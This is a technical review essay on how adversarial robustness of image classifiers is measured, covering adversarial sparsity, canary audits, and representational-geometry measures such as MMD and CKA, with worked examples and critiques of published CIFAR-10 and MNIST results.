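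*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved resistance to both random and adversarial changes. Methods designed for random changes kept clean accuracy higher but left models less resistant to attack. A good score on random changes is therefore no reason to expect a good score against an attacker, although adversarially trained models that score well against an attacker usually score well on random changes too.

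### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj still use an attacker, but they limit it to a very small set of permitted changes to an image and enlarge the set until the attacker succeeds. The average size needed is the image's adversarial sparsity. It is higher when adversarial examples are rarer, because the set must then be larger to include one.

For L2 attacks, they pick a random direction u and allow only changes of length ε that point within an angle α of it. Sparsity is the smallest angle that lets the attacker succeed, averaged over many random directions:

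$$AS_{2}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\min_{\delta \in Adv(x)} \angle(\delta, u)\Big]$$

Adv(x) is the set of full-length changes to an input x that alter the classifier's answer. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90° apart. But for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, an attacker had to turn an average of only 0.180 radians (about 10°) from wherever it started to find a change in Adv(x). For a network with PGD-based adversarial training, the angle was 0.553 radians (about 32°).

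For L-infinity attacks, each of the image's n numbers goes up or down by exactly ε, so the permitted changes are the 2ⁿ corners of a cube. The evaluator picks a random corner and puts its n coordinates in a random order. The attacker may reverse the signs of the first m coordinates but can't change the others. Sparsity is the smallest m that lets the attacker succeed, averaged over many random corners and orders.

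Suppose there are three coordinates, the starting corner is (−, +, −) and the only adversarial corner is (+, +, +). The attacker has to reverse coordinates 1 and 3. If it gains control of the coordinates in the random order 1, 3, 2, the attacker succeeds once it controls two of them. If the order is 1, 2, 3, it needs all three, even though it leaves coordinate 2 unchanged.

This number can be linked to a count of adversarial corners if they are scattered at random. Freeing m coordinates gives the attacker a choice of 2ᵐ corners out of 2ⁿ, so the chance that any one adversarial corner is among them is 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. With k adversarial corners, the chance that all of them are out of reach is (1 − 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. Adding up these chances for every m gives the expected sparsity:

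$$\mathbb{E}[AS_\infty] = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-2^{-j}\big)^k \approx n - \log_2 k$$

With n = 10 and k = 16, one in 64 of the 1,024 corners is adversarial. The attacker should need a choice of about 64 corners, which means six free coordinates, and the approximation n − log₂ k also gives 10 − 4 = 6. The exact sum is about 5.6. Olivier and Raj prove that it always lies between (n − log₂ k)/4 and about n − log₂ k + 1.6, or between 1.5 and 7.6 here.

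### What sparsity depends on

The formula fails if the adversarial corners are clustered together. Suppose a classifier with 3,072 inputs makes a mistake whenever one particular input value increases, so that half of all corners are adversarial. Half of the random starting corners already work. For the other half, the attacker must go, on average, about halfway through the random order before it controls that coordinate. The expected sparsity is therefore about 768, whereas it would be less than 1 if the same number of adversarial corners were scattered at random. The highest L-infinity sparsity that Olivier and Raj measured on any CIFAR-10 network was 277, so this very fragile classifier would have looked more robust than any network they measured.

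They recognise the problem and give a similar example. For L2, they also assume that adversarial examples form patches of about the same size in the models being compared, but they did not measure the patches. If patch sizes differed, a model with a few large patches could have the same sparsity as one with many small ones.

The evaluator uses a restricted form of PGD to decide whether each set contains an adversarial example, so gradient masking can inflate sparsity just as it inflates robust accuracy.

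### Strong and broken defences under the new measure

Olivier and Raj computed sparsity only for images on which an attack can succeed, because the others have no adversarial examples to count. The table shows some of their L-infinity results on CIFAR-10. The last three networks come from the same research that produced leading entries on RobustBench.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity of vulnerable images |
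|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 62.5% | 215 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, extra data | 62.9% | 213 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, no extra data | 65.8% | 202 |

Adversarial training greatly increases sparsity, but the most accurate defended network has the lowest sparsity of the defended networks. Its adversarial examples aren't necessarily more common, because the average covers only images that are still vulnerable. Suppose three vulnerable images have sparsities of 100, 200 and 400, an average of 233. If a better defence makes the third image completely robust, the average falls to 150, although no image has become easier to attack. Olivier and Raj suggest this explanation, which implies that progress on the leaderboard has come partly from removing the last few adversarial examples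 around images that were already nearly safe.

It also means that evaluators shouldn't use the average to rank models with different accuracies. It would be fairer to compare two models on the images that both get wrong under attack. Giving every robust image the maximum sparsity of 3,072 wouldn't solve the problem, because that value is so much larger than the measured ones that the average would mostly reflect robust accuracy.

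Sparsity is more informative for defences that all have 0% accuracy under attack. Olivier and Raj tested three old methods that clean up an image before the model classifies it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, and spatial smoothing blurs neighbouring pixels together.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | L2 sparsity | L-infinity sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
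| None | 88% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |

None of them helped against L2 attacks. Against L-infinity attacks, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing raised sparsity by 24.1 and 20.9 (the paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than its table). Olivier and Raj conclude that these defences remove some adversarial examples, and that gradient masking doesn't explain all of their original success.

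That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the restricted attack having worked properly. The team used a differentiable version of JPEG and substituted usable gradients for the other two methods, as BPDA does. If these substitutes had weakened the attack, the L2 figures would probably have risen too, and they didn't. But the two attacks search different sets, so a substitute gradient might be good enough for one and not the other.

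Another experiment tested sparsity as a guide to better defences. RICAP, which trains a network on images pasted together from pieces of several others, raised an ordinary network's L-infinity sparsity from 56.8 to 105, the largest gain of any method of altering the training images. CutMix, a related method, lowered it to 50.8. Yet earlier research had found that CutMix was the most useful of these methods when combined with adversarial training, and RICAP the least. Choosing between the two by sparsity would therefore have meant choosing the worse one. Olivier and Raj think that RICAP interferes with adversarial training and that someone might find a way to prevent this.

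Sparsity remains informative at budgets where accuracy has reached zero. At large L2 budgets, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one both had almost no accuracy left, but the adversarially trained network's sparsity was more than five times as high. Its sparsity also peaked slightly at 0.5, the budget used in training, so the network was slightly more vulnerable at some smaller budgets. Sparsity counts only changes that use the full budget, so the peak may mean that training removed adversarial examples at exactly that distance but left some closer to the image. The change of slope that Risse and colleagues found at the training budget may have a similar cause.

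### Should a defence get credit for removing 99% of adversarial examples?

Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that eliminates 99% of the adversarial examples around every image. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence, and researchers would call it broken. They argue that this verdict is too harsh, because the defence might be useful where attacks are harder to carry out than on a research dataset, and several such defences, each removing different examples, might work well together.

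However, an attacker needs only one successful change. PGD uses gradients to search for one rather than sampling at random, so making successful changes a hundred times rarer may hardly slow it down.

The sparsity formula supports the reply. Halving the number of adversarial corners adds 1 to sparsity, and removing 99% of them adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which would raise the undefended network's sparsity from 56.8 to 63.4. Feature squeezing raised it by 3.3, which would mean that about 90% of the adversarial corners had gone, but Olivier and Raj count that as no improvement. The imaginary defence would therefore show little improvement on their measure.

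Combining defences doesn't help much either. If the formula held, a sparsity of 56.8 would mean that only about one corner in 10¹⁷ is adversarial. But a 3,072-dimensional cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners, so about 2³⁰¹⁵ of them would still be adversarial. Eliminating them all would take more than 450 defences, each removing 99% of what the others had left. These figures are only illustrative, because the adversarial corners surely aren't scattered at random, but they show that a 99% reduction can still leave a vast number of adversarial inputs in a space this large.

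The number of adversarial examples matters more when the attacker can't aim precisely. An attacker without gradients who tries random changes would need about 100 times as many attempts against the imaginary defence, perhaps 50,000 instead of 500, and a service that limits queries might stop them. A printed pattern has to keep working as the camera moves, so it needs a whole region of successful changes. In such cases a defence deserves credit for making attacks harder. But the evidence should come from running those kinds of attacks and counting the attempts they need, since neither sparsity nor probabilistic robustness directly measures how much harder they become.

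### Planting canaries

Averages can hide a small group of inputs on which a defence is especially weak. To look for such inputs, Jung and Szyller adapted a method from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and test whether the model reveals them. Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels.

The auditor begins by training a reference model on the unaltered data. For each training image that it classifies correctly, the auditor finds the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score, and calculates the margin m(x) by which the correct class leads. The auditor then estimates how small an attacker could make that margin:

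$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, multiplied by the budget. It gives the largest drop in the margin that an L-infinity attack could cause if the gradient stayed constant. Suppose one image has a margin of 3.0 and a gradient sum of 120. At 8/255, its score is 3.0 − 3.8 = −0.8, so an attack should succeed. An image with a smaller margin of 2.0 but a gradient sum of 40 scores 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 and should be safer.

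The auditor picks the images with the lowest scores, replaces their labels with the runner-up class, and trains the defended model from scratch. If 1% of the training images are canaries, the auditor relabels 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. After training, the auditor sets aside any canaries whose wrong label the model didn't learn. For the rest, the auditor uses a PGD attack to try to make the model give the original, correct label. Jung and Szyller call this recovery.

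| Defence | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries learned with the wrong label | Learned canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

All three defences are forms of adversarial training, and all the attacks had a budget of 8/255. With PGD adversarial training, the model learned 337 of the 500 wrong labels, and the attack recovered 307 of those (91.10%). At half the budget, it recovered 61% of them. Jung and Szyller interpret the gap between 36.82% and 91.10% as evidence of failures that the standard evaluation misses.

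### Are the two rates comparable?

Recovery moves an attacked image back to its true class. There is good reason to expect this to be easier than the ordinary attack, which moves an image out of its true class. The attacked image still looks like a member of its true class, and the model has learned that class from thousands of correctly labelled pictures, so the model may give the wrong answer only in a small region around the canary image.

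An earlier study, *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020), gives a baseline for this difference. It used small changes to images to correct the mistakes of the same kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, a budget of 8/255 and no planted canaries. The network's accuracy was 84.08% on clean images, 51.98% under attack and 96.92% when the changes were meant to help. The attack therefore succeeded on 38% of the images the network had got right (32.10/84.08), and the helpful changes corrected 81% of those it had got wrong (12.84/15.92).

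Jung and Szyller's controls support the same conclusion. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same true class and nearly the same score s(x), and left that image's label unchanged. The model still mistook 119 of these 500 images for the runner-up class, and the attack corrected 118 of the 119. They also tried choosing both the images and the wrong labels at random.

| Images attacked | Direction | Success rate |
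|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified test images (Jung and Szyller) | Away from the true class | 37% |
| Correctly classified test images (Tao and colleagues) | Away from the true class | 38% |
| Misclassified test images (Tao and colleagues) | Towards the true class | 81% |
| Random canaries with random labels | Towards the true class | 80% |
| Selected canaries | Towards the true class | 91% |
| Matched images, never relabelled | Towards the true class | 99% |

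Direction accounts for most of the gap. Corrections succeed about 80% of the time even without careful selection, so choosing vulnerable images adds perhaps ten percentage points. The random canaries alone are weak evidence, because the model learned only 3% of their labels (15 images), but their recovery rate is close to the 81% that Tao and colleagues found for natural mistakes. Planting wrong labels doesn't seem to raise the recovery rate, since the matched images that the model got wrong by itself were even easier to correct and needed smaller changes (2.82/255 on average, compared with 3.87/255).

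Jung and Szyller partly accept this. They write that the training data already contains vulnerable images and that relabelling makes the model get them wrong more often, which gives an auditor more cases to study. That is a reasonable use for canaries, but it doesn't make 91.10% a worst-case version of 36.82%.

Recovery also depends on how firmly the model has memorised the wrong labels. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller put up to ten copies of each canary in the training data. With one copy, the model learned 25% of the labels and the attack recovered 66% of those. With ten copies, it learned 60% and the attack recovered only 36% of those. Robust accuracy on ordinary images changed little, from 51.44% to 49.46%. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect strong memorisation rather than a strong defence. This complicates the comparison between the three defences, because TRADES, which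 has the lowest recovery rate, also learned more wrong labels than the other two.

A fairer test would attack specially chosen images in the harmful direction. Jung and Szyller came close by adding ImageNet pictures with suitable CIFAR-10 labels, such as a Pomeranian labelled "dog", to the training data for TRADES. They then attacked the pictures that the model had learned correctly, trying to make it assign them to a particular wrong class. When the added pictures made up 1% of the data, the attack succeeded on 29% of those chosen for being near the decision boundary and 8% of those chosen for being well inside their class. At 5%, the rates were 11% and 14%. How the pictures were chosen had no consistent effect, and none of the rates was higher than the ordinary attack success rate for TRADES, though forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error.

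The audit of certified defences has a similar problem. Under randomised smoothing, the average guaranteed radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. A small radius is to be expected around a wrong answer when the model classifies the surrounding images differently. No attack succeeded inside a guaranteed radius, either for randomised smoothing or for a second certified defence. This finding is more useful because a certificate allows no exceptions, so the test was valid whatever the direction of the attack.

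Tao and colleagues describe an unusual case in which an attacker would want to correct a model's mistakes. A dishonest supplier could alter the images in an acceptance test so that a bad model passes. The researchers trained a network on data in which 90% of the labels were noise, and it had 9.8% accuracy on clean images. Changes to the images that were too small to notice raised its accuracy to 100%. Recovery is the right measure for a buyer worried about this kind of fraud.

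A buyer worried about ordinary attacks can find a defence's weakest inputs more directly by running minimum-norm attacks on correctly classified images and looking at the smallest distances. This works on the finished model, whereas the canary audit requires training the reference model and then a new defended model, which has different weights from the one in use and may behave differently. The model with PGD adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 81.16% with 1% canaries and 84.22% without them.

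## Measuring how an attack moves a classifier's internal representations

Robust accuracy, distance and sparsity all depend on which inputs change a network's answer. Researchers can also measure how far an attack moves an image's representation inside the network. Suppose two classifiers correctly label an attacked picture of a cat, but the attack barely moved the picture's representation in the first and moved it most of the way towards the representations of dogs in the second. Robust accuracy counts both answers as successes, although a slightly stronger attack would probably fool the second classifier.

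### Four measures of movement

A two-unit layer might represent four clean images as the points (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). The six pairwise distances are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so their median is 4.

Normalised displacement is the average distance that an attack moves a representation, divided by the median distance between two clean images:

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_i^{\text{adv}}\rVert_2}{\text{median}_{i,j}\,\lVert h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_j^{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

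Here n is the number of images, and h is an image's representation before or after the attack. The division is necessary because one network's activations may be ten times larger than another's. If the attack moves only the fourth image's representation, from (3, 4) to (0, 0), that representation moves 5 units and the average is 1.25. The normalised displacement is 1.25/4, or 0.31.

Nearest-neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images that still have their own clean version among the k nearest clean images:

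$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[i \in \mathcal{N}_k(h_i^{\text{adv}})\big]$$

With k = 1, the three images that didn't move count as recovered. The fourth doesn't, because its nearest clean image is now the first one, so recovery is 75%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole cloud of clean points with the whole cloud of attacked points, ignoring which attacked point came from which clean one. It uses a kernel k(u, v), a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart:

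$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(C, C) + \bar{k}(A, A) - 2\,\bar{k}(C, A)$$

C is the clean cloud, A is the attacked cloud, and k̄ is the average similarity over all pairs that take one point from each cloud named in the brackets. The first two terms pair points within the same cloud, including each point with itself. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/4²), the squared MMD in the example is about 0.10.

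A permutation test estimates whether the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between clean and attacked representations is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator pools the representations, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. A p-value near zero is strong evidence that the attack changed the distribution of representations.

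Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among the clean images with the pattern among the attacked ones. The linear version is:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

X and Y are matrices of the clean and attacked representations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Each column's average has been subtracted from its entries. The norm with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations are identical apart from a shift, a rotation or a uniform change of scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.59 in the example.

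Now suppose that a different attack makes every image swap places with the one at the opposite corner.

| Measure | Fourth image moves onto the first | Every image swaps with its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised displacement | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| Neighbour recovery (k = 1) | 75% | 0% |
| Squared MMD | 0.10 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.59 | 1 |

If a classifier represents two cat images as the bottom corners of a square and two dog images as the top corners, an attack that moves each image to the opposite corner makes the classifier wrong about all four. MMD is unchanged because the set of points is the same, and CKA is unchanged because it ignores rotation, here of 180 degrees. Real attacks don't swap classes so neatly, but an evaluator who relied on MMD or CKA alone could miss serious damage.

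None of the four measures accounts for the decision boundary. A small shift in the representation can change the classifier's answer if it crosses the boundary, while a much larger shift alongside the boundary can leave the answer unchanged.

### Earlier evidence from MMD, manifolds and CKA

MMD was first used in this field to detect attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that an MMD test usually failed to tell attacked images from clean ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced that failure on CIFAR-10 and blamed it partly on the Gaussian kernel, which treats all regions of the data alike instead of focusing on those where attacked and clean images differ. Their own test used features from a trained classifier, which make the two kinds of image much easier to separate than pixels do.

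In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied the shape of the set of points that a layer produces for one class, which they call a manifold. They define a manifold's width as its radius times the square root of its dimension, so a manifold with radius 2 and dimension 9 has a width of 6. Narrow manifolds are easier to separate with flat boundaries.

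One study compared an ordinary ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and two whose first stage imitates the primate visual cortex and adds random noise. In the last layer before classification, attacks widened the class manifolds most in the ordinary network, less in the noisy ones and least in the adversarially trained one.

They then made 50 attacked versions of each of 100 images and followed each image's cloud of representations through the layers. The adversarially trained network kept the clouds at about the same width. The noisy networks widened them, as the undefended network did, despite being more robust than it. Dapello and colleagues explain that noise already spreads each clean image's representation over a cloud, and a weak attack leaves the image inside that cloud. In support, they trained a linear classifier to tell clean from attacked representations of the same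 image, and it did worse as the attack got weaker.

Displacement alone would therefore underrate a noisy defence, because some of the measured movement would happen without any attack. An evaluator would have to subtract the movement between two runs on the same clean image, or compare the clouds directly.

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA, a similarity measure, to compare a network's representations of clean and attacked images at each layer. In an ordinary network, CKA stayed high in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last one. In an adversarially trained network, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. They describe the clean and attacked representations of robust networks as indistinguishable by similarity measures like CKA.

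But a robust CIFAR-10 network in the same study had 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 44.2% under attack, so the attack fooled it on about half of the images it had classified correctly. If CKA hardly changes through most of a network while the attack succeeds that often, a high CKA value is weak evidence of safety. Other researchers have questioned CKA's reliability for other reasons.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, applied the idea of a manifold to inputs instead of layers. Their manifold for "cat" contains every possible image that the network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the manifold's dimension with the participation ratio:

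$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. Variances of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give 6²/18 = 2, because most of the variation lies in about two directions. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a manifold fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional manifolds had higher robust accuracy.

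This relationship may come partly from the method. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so a network that becomes confident after a tiny change produces samples almost as varied as the starting noise. The dimension would then partly measure how little the noise had to change, which is closely related to how easy the network is to fool. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are usually only 60% to 70% confident in their correct answers.

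### Forty-eight small networks

In these studies, the stability of representations broadly agrees with accuracy under attack, since attacks disturb adversarially trained networks less than undefended ones. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report a case where the two measures disagree, and conclude that they can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

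Ismalej and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Each network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ten outputs. Three networks had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training, using three attacks at five budgets, with three random starting points for each combination of attack and budget. They tested every defended network against all three attacks at the budget used in its training, and measured the representations of 1,000 test images in the 64-unit layer.

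All three attacks take a single step. One is FGSM, and the other two use the gradient g itself instead of only its signs:

$$ \delta_{l_2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad \delta_{l_\infty} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_\infty}$$

The five budgets run from Extreme Low to Extreme High, and ε doubles with each step. It goes from 2/255 to 32/255 for both FGSM and the l∞ attack, and from 0.125 to 2 for the l2 attack.

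They calculated their main geometric results after compressing the 64 dimensions to three with M-PHATE. The underlying method, PHATE, links similar data points in a graph, simulates random walks along the links, and draws a map that places points close together if the walks connect them closely. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) extended this to M-PHATE, which tracks a network's hidden units through training. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) describes M-PHATE as calculating similarities between units within each epoch (one pass through the training data) and between each unit and itself at different epochs, then combining them in a single graph. Units that respond to the same digit gradually move closer together on the resulting map.

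Ismalej and colleagues followed test images instead of hidden units. To map training, they used one slice per epoch. They report that the first hidden layer changed more smoothly than the second, and that the defended networks became unstable earlier in training than the ordinary one, but they judged this by eye and did not measure it. To map the attacks, they used two slices, one of clean images and one of attacked images, and linked each clean image to its attacked version.

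When each network faced the attack used in its own training, the l∞-trained network lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, its representations moved further than those of the other two defences. Its normalised displacement was 0.095 at the Medium budget, 0.153 at High and 0.233 at Extreme High, and its neighbour recovery (k = 10) was 77%, 55% and 30% at the same budgets. The FGSM-trained network had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

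### The l∞ attack is much weaker

The accuracy ranking uses a different attack for each network, while the geometric ranking uses all three for every network. The full accuracy results at the High budget (16/255 for FGSM and the l∞ attack, 1.0 for the l2 attack) allow a fairer comparison.

| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | l2 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
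| FGSM | 90.7% | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| l2 | 91.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| l∞ | 90.9% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

When each network faces the attack it was trained on, the FGSM-trained network loses 18.6 percentage points of accuracy, the l2-trained network 22.0 and the l∞-trained network 8.9. But the l∞-trained network has the lowest accuracy of the three defences under every attack, including the l∞ attack. The same is true at the Low, Medium and Extreme High budgets. At Extreme Low, the three defences are within one percentage point of each other under every attack.

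The l∞-trained network seems to do well because the l∞ attack is easy to resist. At the High setting, this attack lowers an undefended network's accuracy by only 12.7 points, while FGSM lowers it by 59.7. Adversarial training prevented about 69% of the accuracy loss from FGSM, 53% from the l2 attack and 30% from the l∞ attack.

With the same ε, FGSM and the l∞ attack change an image by different amounts. If the gradients at three pixels are 2.0, −0.3 and 0.01 and ε is 0.03, FGSM changes every pixel by the full 0.03. The l∞ attack changes them by 0.03, −0.0045 and 0.00015, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε. Across the MNIST test images at the High budget, the average L2 size of the change was 1.33 for FGSM, 0.76 for the l2 attack and 0.32 for the l∞ attack.

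FGSM and the l∞ attack stay within the same L-infinity budget, so the l∞-trained network's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 53.1%, not 82.1%. A standard evaluation would have ranked it last of the three networks without examining their internal representations.

The formulas also show that the l2 and l∞ attacks push an image in the same direction, along the gradient, and differ only in how far. If so, their results on the ordinary network should depend mainly on the size of the change. They do:

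| Attack and budget | Average L2 size | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, High | 0.32 | 76.6% |
| l2, Medium | 0.38 | 72.5% |
| l∞, Extreme High | 0.64 | 51.4% |
| l2, High | 0.76 | 43.0% |
| l2, Extreme High | 1.50 | 9.2% |

Accuracy also falls with each increase in size across the five smaller changes. The l∞-trained network is thus close to a network trained on a weaker l2 attack. At similar sizes, the l∞-trained and l2-trained networks lose similar amounts of accuracy under their own attacks. The l∞-trained network at High loses 8.9 points to changes of size 0.32, and the l2-trained network at Medium loses 11.2 points to changes of size 0.38.

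Ismalej and colleagues recognise that attacks with the same ε can differ in difficulty, and suggest that future studies match the size of the changes the attacks actually make. They treat the mismatch as a weakness of accuracy that geometry can correct, but measuring accuracy on a common attack also corrects it.

### Scoring a defence on its own training attack

Researchers have warned since at least 2019 that testing models only on the kinds of attack used in training makes them look more robust than they are (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on five kinds of attack at several budgets and tested each network on 32 attacks. Three kinds were norm-bounded, one changed the information in JPEG compression, and one bent the picture slightly. Training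 on strong bending attacks raised accuracy against strong bending but lowered it against every other kind of attack.

Kang and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the range of attack budgets so that different attacks can be compared. A model trained against the smallest budget should be about as accurate as an ordinary model. The largest budget should cause substantial errors even in adversarially trained models, or confuse people. When they deliberately broke this rule, two of the attacks appeared stronger than they were. A single value of ε would not have worked for all five kinds of attack, because bends and brightness changes have no common unit of size.

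Later work tests models on a wider range of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) tests CIFAR-10 models on attacks that were not seen in training and are not limited by a norm. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the model resists all of them. By that measure, two methods that train on several norms were almost twice as accurate as the best model not trained this way. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models on one L-infinity attack and tests them on 23 kinds of change to the input, including 12 adversarial attacks, across six datasets.

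The MNIST results show a milder version of the same problem for the other two defences, the FGSM-trained and l2-trained networks. Each does better than the other networks under the attack it was trained on. The FGSM-trained network also gets more images right under FGSM (72.1%) than under the l2 attack (66.8%), although FGSM is much more damaging to an ordinary network. Its training may have taught it to resist only the particular pattern that FGSM produces. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case, in which FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD. Ismalej and colleagues ran no multi-step attack, so nobody knows how far the 72.1% would fall under one.

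### Do geometry and accuracy disagree on the same attack?

The l∞-trained network also does best on the geometric measures when each network faces its own attack. In the raw 64-dimensional layer at High, its normalised displacement is 0.072, about half the FGSM-trained network's 0.145. Its squared MMD is 0.0004, compared with 0.0024 for the l2-trained network and 0.0032 for the FGSM-trained network.

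Under FGSM, the order of the three networks reverses for both accuracy and geometry. In the three-dimensional map, FGSM moves images by an average of 0.0044 in the FGSM-trained network, 0.0051 in the l2-trained network and 0.0060 in the l∞-trained network. The median distance between clean images is about 0.03 on these maps, so dividing by it doesn't change the order. Accuracy falls in the same order, from 72.1% to 68.4% to 53.1%.

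So the reported reversal comes from comparing accuracy on one set of attacks with geometry on another. Evaluators who measure geometry must still choose attacks, although Ismalej and colleagues hoped they might not have to. In the l∞-trained network at High, for example, normalised displacement is about 0.20 under FGSM but 0.09 under the l∞ attack. An attack that is too weak to change many answers, or that fails because of gradient masking, will usually produce a reassuringly small displacement too.

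Displacement separates defended networks from undefended ones, but accuracy does so almost as well. Ismalej and colleagues compared defended networks with an undefended one in 45 cases, covering three defences, three attacks and five budgets. The defended network's representations never moved further than the undefended network's, and its accuracy was higher in 44 cases and tied in the other.

The squared MMD in the raw layer comes closest to a genuine disagreement. At High, it is:

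| Training | FGSM attack | l2 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0096 | 0.0041 | 0.0008 |
| FGSM | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| l2 | 0.0044 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| l∞ | 0.0057 | 0.0022 | 0.0004 |

Under the l2 attack, the l∞-trained network has the lowest MMD of any network, although it is eight to eleven points less accurate than the other two defended networks. The differences in MMD are no larger than the variation between random starting points, so the result is better described as MMD failing to detect the weaker defence than as MMD ranking it best.

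### Raw activations and the three-dimensional map

Neighbour recovery differs greatly between the raw layer and the map. When FGSM attacks the ordinary network at High, it is 87.4% in the raw layer and 24.7% on the map. The attack and the network are the same in both cases, so the compression accounts for the whole difference.

The network's last layer computes its answer from the 64 raw activations and never uses the map, so recovery is better measured in those 64 dimensions. Recovery on the map is 24.7%, close to the network's 29.6% accuracy under this attack, but that doesn't make the map a better measure of the damage. In the 64 dimensions, most attacked images still have their own clean version among their ten nearest clean neighbours, even though the network mislabels most of them. The FGSM-trained network shows how both can be true. FGSM moves its representations by an average of 3.4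 units, while two clean images are typically 23 units apart, so recovery is 99.3%. Accuracy still falls from 90.7% to 72.1%, because some images lie close enough to the boundary for a short step to take them across.

Recovery should drop somewhat when 64 dimensions are reduced to three. The map has far less room to keep images apart, so many unrelated images can end up closer to an attacked image than its own clean version is.

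The way the map links clean and attacked images creates another difficulty. If d is the distance between an image and its attacked version, the strength of the link between them is:

$$w = \exp\!\big(-(d/\sigma)^2\big)$$

Ismalej and colleagues set σ to the average of these distances in each network. Suppose an attack moves two images by 1 and 3 units in one network, and by 10 and 30 units in another. The averages are 2 and 20, so the links have strengths of 0.78 and 0.11 in both networks, even though the representations moved ten times as far in the second. Setting σ this way therefore removes part of the difference in movement that the map is supposed to measure. The rest of the graph may restore some of it, but the displacement on the map isn't simply proportional to the real one.

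The permutation test assumes that the samples are independent, as Gao and colleagues point out, and that assumption fails in both spaces. They found that the test raises too many false alarms when, for example, an attacker makes several attacked images from one original. Here, each attacked image has its clean original in the other group, which makes the test less likely to detect a difference. If an attack barely moves the images, the attacked group is almost a copy of the clean one, and the two are more alike than random halves of the pooled data.

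That explains the very high p-values. For the l∞-trained network under its own attack at High, the p-value is 0.997 in the raw layer and 0.218 on the map. If the two groups were independent samples from the same distribution, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of gathering near 1. A high value therefore doesn't show that the attack left the distribution unchanged. A better test would randomly swap the clean and attacked versions within each pair.

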